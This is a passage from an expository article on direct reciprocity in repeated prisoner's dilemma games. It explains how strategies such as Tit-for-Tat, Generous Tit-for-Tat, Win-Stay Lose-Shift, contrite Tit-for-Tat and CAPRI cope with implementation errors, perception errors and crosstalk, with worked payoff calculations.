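# Direct reciprocity with crosstalk and errors in repeated games

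## Repeated games and strategies that answer a partner's last move

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between people who meet repeatedly and answer each other's past conduct in kind. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), by Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, gives the examples of neighbours who take turns collecting each other's children from school and students who correct each other's work. Direct reciprocity works only if people respond to each partner according to that partner's own past conduct. Suppose that Bob regularly deals with Alice and Charlie. Charlie has just defected on Bob, meaning he withheld his help. When Bob next meets Alice, he defects on her, even though she cooperated with him at their last meeting.

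Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) introduced this case in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* and called the effect crosstalk. If Bob had only made an error in carrying out his move, the harm would have stayed within his game with Alice, because nobody else responds to what happens there. Crosstalk carries a defection from one game into another, and if Alice is prone to it too, she may then defect against someone who has never met Charlie.

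Most of the theory of direct reciprocity treats each pair's game in isolation, so it can't account for Bob's mistake. It is still the place to start, because models of crosstalk use the same game, strategies and method of calculating payoffs.

That theory began in biology. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers modeled how natural selection can work against cheaters, who accept help without returning it. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses, the warning cries of birds, and people. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament, in which each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other. He later traced his interest in the game to international politics and the risk of nuclear war (Axelrod 1992, *Citation Classic Commentary*). Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit-for-Tat,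 cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's last move. It won both this tournament and a second one. Axelrod and the biologist William D. Hamilton drew on the tournament in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), where they argued that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and can resist invasion once established.

### The donation game

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Take b = 3 and c = 1 throughout. A player's payoff in one round is then:

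| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, because a defector avoids the cost of cooperating. A player who will never see the partner again therefore does better to defect, whatever the partner does. Both players reason this way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

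Repetition matters because a player's move can change what the partner does in the next round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and the partner plays Tit-for-Tat. A player who always cooperates gets 2 in each round, while one who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 0 after that. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the cooperator's expected total is 2/(1 − δ), which exceeds the defector's 3 when δ is above 1/3. In general, δ has to exceed c/b, a condition that Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) recover from their own model in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. The condition is easy to meet here, since the average game lasts only 1.5 rounds at δ = 1/3. Much of the theory simplifies further by assuming the game never ends and comparing average payoffs per round.

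### Strategies as points on a square

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history of play. There are too many such rules to study at once, so researchers often consider only reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. Two probabilities describe a reactive strategy: the player cooperates with probability p if the partner has just cooperated, and with probability q if the partner has just defected. In support of simple rules like these, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, cite experiments showing that people have trouble recalling what their partners did, especially when they have several partners to track.

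Every reactive strategy is a point on a square, with p running from left to right and q from bottom to top. ALLD, which always defects, is the bottom left corner, (0, 0). ALLC, which always cooperates, is the top right corner, (1, 1). Tit-for-Tat (TFT) is the bottom right corner, (1, 0). Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) strategies lie on the right-hand edge, between TFT and ALLC. They have the form (1, q), with q between 0 and 1, so a GTFT player always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. The top left corner, (0, 1), is the opposite of TFT, and LaPorte and Nowak (2023) report in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* that it does poorly in evolutionary simulations.

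The difference r = p − q measures how much the partner's last move affects a player's chance of cooperating. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) calls it the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for TFT and 0 for ALLC and ALLD, which ignore the partner's moves. For GTFT it is 1 − q, so more forgiveness means less reciprocity.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS) cannot be represented by a point on the square. A WSLS player repeats their last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. With the payoffs in the table, 2 and 3 count as good, and −1 and 0 as bad. If the partner has just cooperated, a WSLS player who also cooperated got 2 and cooperates again, while one who defected got 3 and defects again. No single value of p can describe both responses. WSLS belongs to the larger class of memory-one strategies, which depend on both players' last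 moves and need four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round. If we write the player's own move first and list the outcomes in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1). It cooperates after any round in which both players cooperated or both defected. In the same notation, a reactive strategy is (p, q, p, q).

### Working out the long-run payoffs

A player's average payoff in the repeated donation game depends only on how often each player cooperates. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of the rounds and player 2 in a fraction x₂, then player 1 averages 3x₂ − x₁ per round, regardless of the order of the moves. This is true only of games in which cooperating costs a player the same amount whether or not the partner cooperates too, a property that *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls "equal gains from switching".

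The two rates follow from the strategies. When the partner cooperates at rate x, a reactive player responds to those rounds by cooperating with probability p and to the remaining 1 − x with probability q. The player's own rate is therefore px + q(1 − x), or q + (p − q)x. If both players are reactive, this holds in both directions:

x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Putting the second equation into the first, and the first into the second, gives the solution that Rossetti and colleagues use for a pair playing a single game:

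x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Suppose player 1 uses GTFT with q = 1/3, so that r₁ = 2/3. Player 2 uses the strategy (1/2, 0), cooperating with probability 1/2 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. Then r₂ = 1/2 and the denominator is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Player 1 cooperates at rate (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and player 2 at rate (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The average payoff per round is 3 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for player 1 and 3 × 1/2 − 1/4 = 5/4 for player 2.

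Applying the same pair of equations round by round shows how play approaches its long-run cooperation rates. If both players open with cooperation, player 1 cooperates with probability 2/3 in the third round and 5/9 in the fifth, while player 2 does so with probability 1/2 and 1/3. These probabilities keep falling towards 1/2 and 1/4, and any other opening would lead to the same values. The important exception is when two TFT players meet. Then r₁r₂ = 1, so the denominator is zero and the equations require only that x₁ equal x₂. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists TFT among the corner cases in which the first move matters. Two TFT players who make the same opening move repeat it forever, whether it is cooperation or defection. For the same reason, a single mistake can do them a lot of harm.

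Player 2 came out well ahead of player 1 in the example, but would have earned more by cooperating more. Someone who cooperates at rate x with this GTFT player receives cooperation at rate 1/3 + 2x/3, and so earns 3(1/3 + 2x/3) − x = 1 + x. The grudging reciprocator gets 5/4, an ALLD player gets 1, and a partner who always cooperates gets 2. Wolfe and Plotkin give the general rule that each additional unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by br, where r is the partner's degree of reciprocity, so cooperating is worthwhile if r exceeds c/b. The earlier condition on δ follows the same logic, since a cooperative act must raise the chance of a cooperative reply by more than c/b. It can fail to do so if the partner is unresponsive or the game is likely to end first.

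### Equilibrium, invasion and imitation

A strategy is a (symmetric) Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to itself: when everyone uses it, nobody can gain by switching to something else. In a single round of the donation game, only defection qualifies. To check a reactive strategy in the repeated game, it is enough to compare what ALLC and ALLD earn against it, because a partner's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the partner's rate of cooperation. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, used this kind of comparison to find every reactive equilibrium in a broad family of games that includes this one. With b = 3 and c = 1, their theorem leaves these:

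- the strategies (1, q) with q at most 2/3, whose users cooperate with each other (TFT, where q = 0, has to open with cooperation);
- the strategies (p, 0) with p at most 1/3, whose users end up defecting on each other, ALLD among them;
- the strategies on the line p − q = 1/3, known as equalizers because the partner gets the same long-run payoff whatever the partner does.

Cooperation and defection are therefore both equilibria. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which one a population will reach, so much of the literature studies how strategies evolve.

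Evolutionary models start from a population of residents who all use one strategy and add a single mutant with another. The mutant meets almost only residents, so it can invade if it earns more against them than they earn against each other. Residents who play GTFT earn 2 from one another, while a lone ALLD player, whose defections they forgive with probability q, earns 3q. The defector therefore spreads if q is above 2/3, but fails at q = 1/3, where it earns only 1.

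LaPorte and Nowak found that a line drawn on the square from the resident strategy to the TFT corner shows which mutants can invade. All strategies on the line cooperate with copies of themselves at the same rate, q/(1 − p + q), and strategies above it do so more often. If the residents' degree of reciprocity, r, exceeds c/b, every mutant above the line earns more than they do; if r is less than c/b, every mutant below the line does. For example, residents at (0.8, 0.2) cooperate with each other half the time, and because their r of 0.6 exceeds c/b, any strategy above the line can invade them. GTFT residents always cooperate with each other, so no strategy can be more cooperative, and none can earn more than they do as long as q is below 2/3.

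Some mutants can do equally well, though. A mutant that forgives slightly more than the GTFT residents gets the same payoff of 2 against them as they get against each other, because nobody defects and there is nothing to forgive. Such a mutant is neutral, so its chance of taking over a population of N players is 1/N, the same as any other player's. A series of these chance takeovers can change the population's strategy without any difference in payoffs, a process called neutral drift.

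In models of cultural evolution, strategies spread by imitation. Glynatsi and colleagues use a common version in which a randomly chosen learner compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the learner's. The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the learner copies with probability 1/2, and at large β it copies almost only role models with higher payoffs. With β = 1, a defector with a payoff of 1 copies a GTFT player with a payoff of 2 with probability 0.73, while the GTFT player would copy the defector with probability 0.27. Occasionally a learner adopts a random strategy instead, which introduces mutants.

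The choice of process affects the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin replaced imitation with simulated learners who adjust their own p and q in whatever direction raises their payoff fastest. The population ended at ALLD when all the learners adjusted at the same rate, but approached GTFT when their rates differed.

Under imitation, populations tend to cycle between defection and cooperation. Strategies close to TFT are the most likely to displace ALLD, since a TFT player loses to a defector only in the opening round and earns 2 per round with any other TFT player. Once everyone cooperates, neutral drift can raise q. When q exceeds 2/3, defectors do better than the residents and return. The average cooperation rate depends on how long the population stays in each part of the cycle. In the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, with payoffs averaged over all games, players cooperated 52% of the time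 at b/c = 3 and 98% at b/c = 10.

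## What mistakes do to Tit-for-Tat, and strategies that recover from them

The calculations so far assume that players always do what their strategy prescribes and always see correctly what their partner did. In an implementation error, a player does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes, and both players see the resulting move. In a perception error, a player mistakes the partner's cooperation for defection or the reverse, and the partner does not know it. For example, a neighbour who forgets her turn to collect the children makes an implementation error. If she collects them but the other family believes she forgot, that family makes a perception error. Let ε be the probability of an implementation error in each move, and η the probability of a perception error.

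### A slip between two Tit-for-Tat players

Suppose Alice and Bob both play TFT and have cooperated from the start, until Alice defects by mistake. In the next round, Bob copies her defection, while Alice copies his cooperation from the round before. In the round after that, Alice defects because Bob did, and Bob cooperates because Alice did. They continue to take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move as TFT prescribes.

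Only another error can end this alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate in that round and keep cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and keep defecting until a third error starts the alternation again. These two errors are equally likely. When errors are rare, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, so each player cooperates in half of all rounds.

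Two TFT players cooperate half the time in the long run at any error rate above zero. If slips reverse moves with probability ε, a player who means to cooperate with probability p does so with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so TFT changes from (1, 0) to (1 − ε, ε). Two players with the same reactive strategy (p, q) cooperate at rate q/(1 − p + q), which for this strategy is ε/(ε + ε) = 1/2. Perception errors at rate η turn (p, q) into ((1 − η)p + ηq, (1 − η)q + ηp), so TFT becomes (1 − η, η) and the rate is again 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 1 per round, the same as by tossing coins, instead of the 2 from full cooperation.

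The error rate does affect how soon this happens. If both players mean to cooperate in the first round, each cooperates in round t with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^t/2. At ε = 1%, the probability falls to 75% after 34 rounds and averages 62% over the 200 rounds of Axelrod's first tournament. At ε = 0.1%, it takes 346 rounds to fall to 75%. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that the performance of TFT deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. In a short game with very rare errors, though, TFT players may never make a mistake.

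### What a little forgiveness repairs

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, as GTFT does. Suppose Alice and Bob both use GTFT with q = 1/3. When Alice slips, Bob retaliates with probability 2/3. If he does, Alice retaliates with probability 2/3, and so on. One mistake leads on average to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections, counting the slip itself. If players slip in 1% of their moves, slightly under 3% of all moves should therefore be defections.

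The exact calculation for implementation errors, with ε = 0.01, is:

p = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

q = 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 0.3367

cooperation rate = 0.3367 / (1 − 0.99 + 0.3367) ≈ 97.1%

For perception errors, with η = 0.01, it is:

p = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9933

q = 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.34

cooperation rate = 0.34 / (1 − 0.9933 + 0.34) ≈ 98.1%

Perception errors reduce cooperation less than slips do here. A slip is always a defection, but a GTFT player who mistakes a partner's cooperation for defection sometimes forgives it, and so defects only with probability 2/3. The cooperation rate is therefore 1.9 percentage points below 100%, compared with 2.9 for slips.

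### The limit on generosity

Forgiveness also makes defection more attractive. Cooperating with a reactive partner pays only if the better reply it brings, worth b(p − q), covers the cost c. For GTFT, p is 1 and the condition becomes

q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/3. Above this value, ALLD mutants could invade in the error-free game. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, credit GTFT to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

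Errors lower the limit a little. A slip sometimes reverses the partner's reply, so an extra act of cooperation raises the partner's chance of cooperating by only (1 − 2ε)(p − q). *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) gives the resulting limit as 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). At ε = 1%, it falls from 0.667 to 0.660. Once ε reaches (1 − c/b)/2, or 1/3 in the example, the limit is zero and even TFT gives a partner no reason to cooperate. Perception errors shrink p − q by the same factor, with η in place of ε, while crosstalk requires a separate calculation.

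Staying below the limit keeps defectors out, but it leaves an opening for ALLC. The table gives the average payoff per round against a population of GTFT players when everyone, including the mutant, slips in 1% of their moves:

| Strategy used against GTFT residents | Residents' q = 1/3 | Residents' q = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 1.960 | 1.970 |
| **The residents' own GTFT** | 1.942 | 1.970 |
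| **ALLD** | 1.020 | 1.970 |

When q is 1/3, ALLC does slightly better than GTFT. A player who retaliates saves c but loses b(1 − 2ε)(1 − q) through the partner's response, which is a net loss whenever q is below the limit. The threat of retaliation still deters defectors. Without errors, there would be nothing to retaliate against, and the two strategies would do equally well.

Lesigang and colleagues proved that a reactive strategy's payoff against itself is a weighted average of what ALLC and ALLD earn against it, with weights equal to how often the strategy cooperates and defects against itself. Errors make both weights positive. If ALLC and ALLD earn different amounts, the average is less than the larger amount, so a player gains by switching to whichever of the two earns more. GTFT can therefore be an exact equilibrium under errors only if both earn the same, which happens only at the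 limit.

At that point GTFT is an equalizer. Boerlijst and colleagues proved that such strategies fix the partner's long-run payoff. Their proof is easiest to follow without errors, when the limit is 2/3. The move a GTFT player has just made counts as a probability of cooperating, 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. For the next round, this probability falls by one third of any amount the partner has just earned above 2, or rises by one third of any shortfall. If the partner defected on a cooperator and earned 3, it falls from 1 to 2/3. If the partner cooperated with a defector and earned −1, it rises from 0 to 1. A probability can't end up more than 1 away from where it started, however long the game lasts, so the partner's earnings above and below 2 must nearly cancel. After N rounds the partner's average payoff differs from 2 by at most 3/N.

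Deterring defectors and deterring ALLC therefore require different levels of generosity. A GTFT population with q = 1/3 has a large advantage over a lone defector but a small disadvantage against ALLC. At the limit, no strategy has an advantage, so ALLC is no longer favoured but defectors can drift in. This matters less when errors are rare. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that as errors become vanishingly rare, almost all of the strategies that sustain cooperation in an error-free game remain approximate equilibria, because the gain from deviating shrinks towards zero. In the table, with errors in 1% of moves, the gain is 0.018 per round.

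The gain is far larger in a population of TFT players, who never forgive. At the same error rate, they earn 1 from one another, while a lone ALLC player among them earns 1.95. Baek and colleagues simulated a population of 100 that could use only ALLC, ALLD, TFT and its opposite, anti-Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates only after the partner has defected. TFT mutants could displace ALLD, but ALLC then displaced TFT, and ALLD displaced ALLC. With errors in 1% of moves and moderate selection, the population spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. One reason is that a single ALLC player has an immediate advantage among TFT players, while a TFT player among defectors has none until there is a second one to cooperate with.

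### Win-Stay Lose-Shift

Two WSLS players can recover from mistakes without randomizing. Suppose again that Alice slips while she and Bob are cooperating. She earns 3, a good payoff, so she defects again. Bob earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the slip. Counting the slip, there are three defections, the same as the average for GTFT with q = 1/3, and the long-run cooperation rate at ε = 1% is again 97.1%.

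WSLS recovers equally well from perception errors. It cooperates only after both players have made the same move, so a player who misreads the partner's move does the opposite of what WSLS would otherwise prescribe, just as in a slip. Recovery then follows the same course, and at η = 1% the cooperation rate is again 97.1%.

A defector can exploit a WSLS player only every other round. The WSLS player cooperates and earns −c, switches to defection and earns 0, then switches back to cooperation. The defector's payoff alternates between b and 0, averaging b/2. WSLS players earn b − c from each other, so they do better than the defector if b exceeds 2c and errors are rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, they earn 2 per round and the defector averages 1.5.

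WSLS also resists ALLC, unlike GTFT below the limit. A WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC partner earns 3 and keeps defecting until another error occurs, so in the long run it cooperates only half the time. At ε = 1%, an ALLC mutant therefore earns 0.51 per round against WSLS residents, who earn 1.94 from each other. Without errors, the mutant would be neutral. Errors can thus make WSLS evolutionarily stable, meaning any rare mutant does worse than the residents. Park and colleagues note that this happens when b/c is large enough and errors are rare enough.

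Simulations confirm that the cost of cooperation matters. When Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and kept the cost low, the population spent 26.0% of its time at WSLS and 10.9% at ALLD. When they raised the cost above half the benefit, it spent 7.8% at WSLS and 26.6% at ALLD. With a low cost and strong selection, it spent almost all of its time at WSLS.

This line of work began with Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They ran long evolutionary simulations with many probabilistic strategies and found that WSLS, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. WSLS has trouble getting started, though, because against ALLD it loses 1 in every other round, while TFT loses only in the first round and after errors. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that both WSLS and GTFT do very poorly among defectors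 and need another strategy to create a cooperative environment first. However, Baek and colleagues found that selection could favour a WSLS mutant even when everyone else played ALLD, in a population of 100 where cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly.

### Contrition

Another repair, contrite Tit-for-Tat, keeps TFT's firmness towards defectors but has players accept punishment for their own mistakes. Robert Sugden proposed it in a 1986 book on rights and cooperation, and Robert Boyd studied how mistakes affect stability in 1989. Boerlijst and colleagues define the strategy by whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player is in good standing after cooperating, or after defecting when provoked, which means that the player was in good standing and the partner was not. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. A contrite TFT player starts by cooperating and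 then cooperates unless provoked.

If Alice defects by mistake, she loses her good standing. This provokes Bob to defect in the next round, but he keeps his good standing because the punishment was deserved. Alice has no grounds to retaliate, so she cooperates and regains hers. After that, both players cooperate.

This works only if Alice and Bob agree on what happened. Suppose that both cooperated but Alice thinks Bob defected. She considers him in bad standing and defects, believing she is entitled to. Bob knows he cooperated, so he considers her defection unprovoked and punishes it in the next round. Alice cooperates in that round because she thinks the matter is settled. She sees Bob defect for no reason and punishes him in the following round, just as he returns to cooperation. They now alternate defections like two TFT players, except that each believes the other started it.

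Boerlijst and colleagues introduced a related strategy called Remorse, whose users cooperate if they were in bad standing in the previous round or if both players cooperated. It takes one round longer to recover from a slip, because both players defect once before making up. The next table follows Alice's slip under four strategies, with her move first and C and D standing for cooperation and defection:

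| Both players use | Alice slips | Next round | Second round after | Third round after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| **WSLS** | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| **Contrite TFT** | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| **Remorse** | DC | CD | DD | CC |

Unlike WSLS and GTFT, contrite TFT combines evolutionary stability when the only mistakes are slips with the ability to invade a population of defectors as easily as TFT does. To handle misperceptions as well, Boerlijst and colleagues changed the rules for standing so that they depend only on a variable internal to the player. They called the resulting strategy Prudent Pavlov and found that it is evolutionarily stable and withstands both kinds of error. Contrite TFT's difficulty with misperceptions arises more generally in games with private monitoring, where each player sees only a private, noisy signal of the other's moves.

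The best strategy for recovering from mistakes also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and WSLS using tournaments, simulations and theory, with noise in the form of implementation errors. Generous TFT was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite TFT was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. WSLS was not robust. This need not contradict the evolutionary simulations in which WSLS did well, since those let the population change until WSLS players met mostly one another. Because Wu and Axelrod studied implementation errors, their results do not support contrition among players who misread each other's moves.

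### When players take turns

In all of these examples the players move at the same time, but in many exchanges of help they don't. Park and colleagues mention people asking for favours and vampire bats giving blood to each other. In the alternating donation game, players take turns choosing whether to help, and each one sees the other's latest move before choosing.

The effect of a mistake depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. If two TFT players take turns and Alice defects by mistake, Bob copies her, she copies him, and both defect until the next error. WSLS also fails to recover when players take turns. Each player compares the last two moves, one by each player, and cooperates if they match, so after a mistake play repeats a cycle of two defections and one cooperation. In the simultaneous game, both WSLS players react to the same round and return to cooperation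 together, but players who take turns never react to the same pair of moves.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a strategy that recovers from mistakes. They studied 26 simple deterministic rules, each with at most two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The most successful, which they named Forgiver, answers a first defection with a single defection and then tries cooperation again, even if the partner has defected a second time. After Alice's slip, Bob defects once, Alice defects once in reply, and then both return to cooperation.

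With b = 3, c = 1, errors in 5% of moves and 100 rounds, two Forgiver players earned 174.8 each, compared with 106.5 each for two WSLS players and 104.5 each for two TFT players. Players who always cooperated except by error would have earned 190 each. An ALLD player could exploit Forgiver in every second round, but earned 148.4, less than Forgiver players earned from each other.

Zagorsky and colleagues then started populations from many random mixtures of the 26 strategies. In 77% of cases the population settled into a mixture in which 82.6% of players used Forgiver. Most of the others used strategies that soon became unconditionally cooperative, with some TFT and a few WSLS players. In 18% of cases everyone ended up playing Grim, which means cooperating until the partner first defects and always defecting after that. In the other 5% everyone ended up playing ALLD. The population reached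 the Forgiver mixture in 33% of cases when the benefit of cooperation, b, was 2, and in 93% when it was 5.

Forgiver succeeded partly because it competed against only a few strategies. Park and colleagues allowed players to use any memory-one strategy, including ones that randomize, and identified every cooperative equilibrium of the alternating game. They proved that a player facing a memory-one partner gains nothing from remembering their own last move, so it is enough to check whether ALLC, ALLD, TFT or anti-Tit-for-Tat would do better than the strategy in question. Without errors, the equilibria are the same as in the simultaneous game, apart from one class in which players alternate between cooperation and defection. With errors, no deterministic cooperative strategy is an equilibrium.

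The cooperative equilibria that remain form a line. All of them prescribe cooperation whenever the partner has just cooperated. At one end is GTFT at its limit, and at the other is a strategy that Park and colleagues call Stochastic Firm-but-Fair. A player who uses it always defects after being exploited and cooperates with a certain probability after both have defected. That probability is

((1 − 2ε)b − c) / ((1 − 2ε)(b + εc)),

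or about 0.66 with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 1%. Forgiver corresponds to a probability of 1, which is too forgiving. The probability has to be exact for the same reason as GTFT's q: if it were any higher or lower, either ALLC or TFT would earn more than the residents. Even at the exact value, some cooperative mutants do equally well and can spread by neutral drift. In the simultaneous game, by contrast, WSLS can be evolutionarily stable.

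This difference also shows up when strategies evolve. Park and colleagues found almost identical cooperation rates in the two games when nobody made errors. With errors in 2% of moves, cooperation was consistently lower when players took turns, especially at intermediate benefits. The gap was often small because even a stable strategy eventually disappears from a finite population, so average cooperation also depends on how quickly a cooperative strategy returns.

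A changing environment can also affect the comparison. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, modelled players who take turns and whose actions improve or degrade a shared resource, which determines the benefit of cooperation. Taking turns generally reduced cooperation in this setting as well. However, players cooperated 48% of the time when their actions changed the resource, compared with 28% when the benefit was always high and 13% when it was always low. The advantage persisted when players made implementation errors. Defection harmed players even if their partners forgave it, because it degraded the resource.

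### Friendly rivals

GTFT and WSLS players recover from errors but lose to defectors. With q = 1/3 and no errors, a GTFT player facing ALLD earns −1/3 per round while the defector earns 1. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, asked whether a strategy could restore cooperation after an error and still guarantee that its user never earns less than the partner in the long run. They call such a strategy a friendly rival. TFT is a friendly rival when there are no errors. With errors, a friendly rival has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones, although the two look the same when they happen.

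A longer memory lets a player tell them apart by what the partner does next. Murase and Baek searched all deterministic strategies that depend on the last one, two or three rounds, assuming that slips are very rare. They found no friendly rivals with a memory of one round and only 8 among the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two. With a memory of three rounds they found about 7 trillion, or only one in every 2.6 million.

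Most of these would be hard to describe in words. Murase and Baek picked out one that follows five rules, which they named CAPRI after the initials of cooperate, accept, punish, recover and defect. A CAPRI player:

- cooperates as long as both players have been cooperating;
- cooperates and accepts one punishment after defecting by mistake;
- punishes a partner's defection once and then cooperates again;
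- returns to cooperation if either player cooperates during a spell of mutual defection;
- defects in every other situation.

After Alice's slip, Bob punishes her once while she cooperates, and then both cooperate, just as under contrite TFT. No friendly rival could recover faster, since Bob has to defect at least once to make up for what he lost. If Alice tries to exploit him by accepting her punishment and then defecting again, Bob recognizes that her behaviour no longer fits a single mistake and stops cooperating. He needs to remember three rounds to do this. With only two, he would treat each defection as a new accident, and Alice could defect twice for every punishment.

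Murase and Baek also wanted strategies that earn more than ALLC when paired with it, because ALLC players might otherwise spread by drift and allow defectors to invade. CAPRI meets this condition, and when introduced into evolving populations of memory-one strategies, it came to dominate over a wide range of benefits, population sizes and error rates.

CAPRI's success depends on both players seeing each mistake. If a perception error makes Alice believe that Bob defected, she punishes him. He takes this for an unprovoked defection and punishes her, and within a few rounds each has seen a pattern that fits none of the cooperative rules. Both then defect until something disrupts the pattern. CAPRI's strict rules protect a player from exploitation but make no allowance for two honest players who remember the game differently, whereas a GTFT player can forgive without knowing who is right.

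### Longer memory and the cost of errors

CAPRI players need three rounds of memory to distinguish an accident from exploitation. A player can also use a longer memory to adjust the amount of forgiveness. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues studied strategies that respond to the partner's last n moves, and obtained the simplest result for players who only count how many of those moves were defections. Such a strategy sustains full cooperation in equilibrium if its user always cooperates after n cooperative moves, and after k defections cooperates with probability at most

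1 − (k/n)(c/b).

With n = 1, this is the familiar limit on GTFT. With n = 3, b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. With a longer memory, a single defection reduces cooperation by a smaller amount, c/(nb), but the reduction lasts n rounds. The total reduction is c/b for any memory length, just enough to cancel what the partner saved by defecting. A player at these limits therefore retaliates against a slip as much in total as a GTFT player at the limit does, but spreads the retaliation over n rounds.

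These conditions apply to games without errors. If errors occur at a fixed rate above zero, the known cooperative equilibria of this type are again equalizers. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues found that GTFT is the only one with a memory of one round, and that longer memories allow variants in which players delay some punishment. They could not determine whether other cooperative equilibria exist.

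In their evolutionary simulations, players with longer memories cooperated more, although the improvement was much smaller if they could only count defections. The timing of a defection mattered even though the equilibrium conditions allow players to ignore it. Strategies that evolved with a memory of two rounds punished a defection more if it happened in the last round than in the round before. This is because mutants in the simulations almost never cooperate with certainty after full cooperation. Their slight tendency to defect acts much like noise, and prompt punishment proved more robust among such players.

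In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) calculated how high b/c must be for players on a network to cooperate more than half the time under weak selection, meaning that payoffs only weakly influence whom players imitate. For a network on which one-shot games require b/c to exceed 10, their formulas give a threshold of 3.4 for repeated games without errors if players choose among the four deterministic reactive strategies, and 1.9 if they choose among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. Even rare implementation errors return the threshold for the four reactive strategies to 10, so repetition no longer helps cooperation. Baek and colleagues had found something similar for unstructured populations, where ALLD was the most common of the four strategies at every cost of cooperation under errors and weak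 selection.

The memory-one strategies keep their advantage when errors are rare but lose it as errors become more frequent. If players can randomize, the benefit of repetition declines steadily with the error rate instead of vanishing at once. Longer memories generally help cooperation in these calculations if the games last long enough for players to use them. Players who remember their own moves as well as their partner's cooperate more when errors are rare, but players who respond only to their partner's moves do better when errors are frequent. This is also true for memories longer than one round.

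## Cooperative equilibria when each player remembers a different history

Contrite TFT can repair a slip because both players have the same record of the game, but it breaks down after a misperception because their records differ. Differing records also make cooperative equilibria harder to find. If Alice sees a defection, she can't tell whether Bob defected or she misread him. If she then defects, Bob has to guess whether she is punishing him or he misread her. Each player's best move depends on what the other saw, but neither knows what that was.

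Economists distinguish three kinds of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, both players see every move, as they do when the only errors are unintended moves. Under public monitoring, they see the same noisy signal of each other's moves. Under private monitoring, each player sees only their own noisy signal. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, give examples from cartels. If firms cannot observe each other's output but all see the market price, the price is a public signal. A low price may set off a price war even though nobody cheated, but every firm knows when the war begins. A firm that suspects its rivals of secret price cuts can see only its own sales figures, which are a private signal.

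Perception errors at rate η are a simple form of private monitoring. Suppose the errors are independent, so Alice is equally likely to misread Bob whether or not he misreads her.

### Why a player ignores a bad signal

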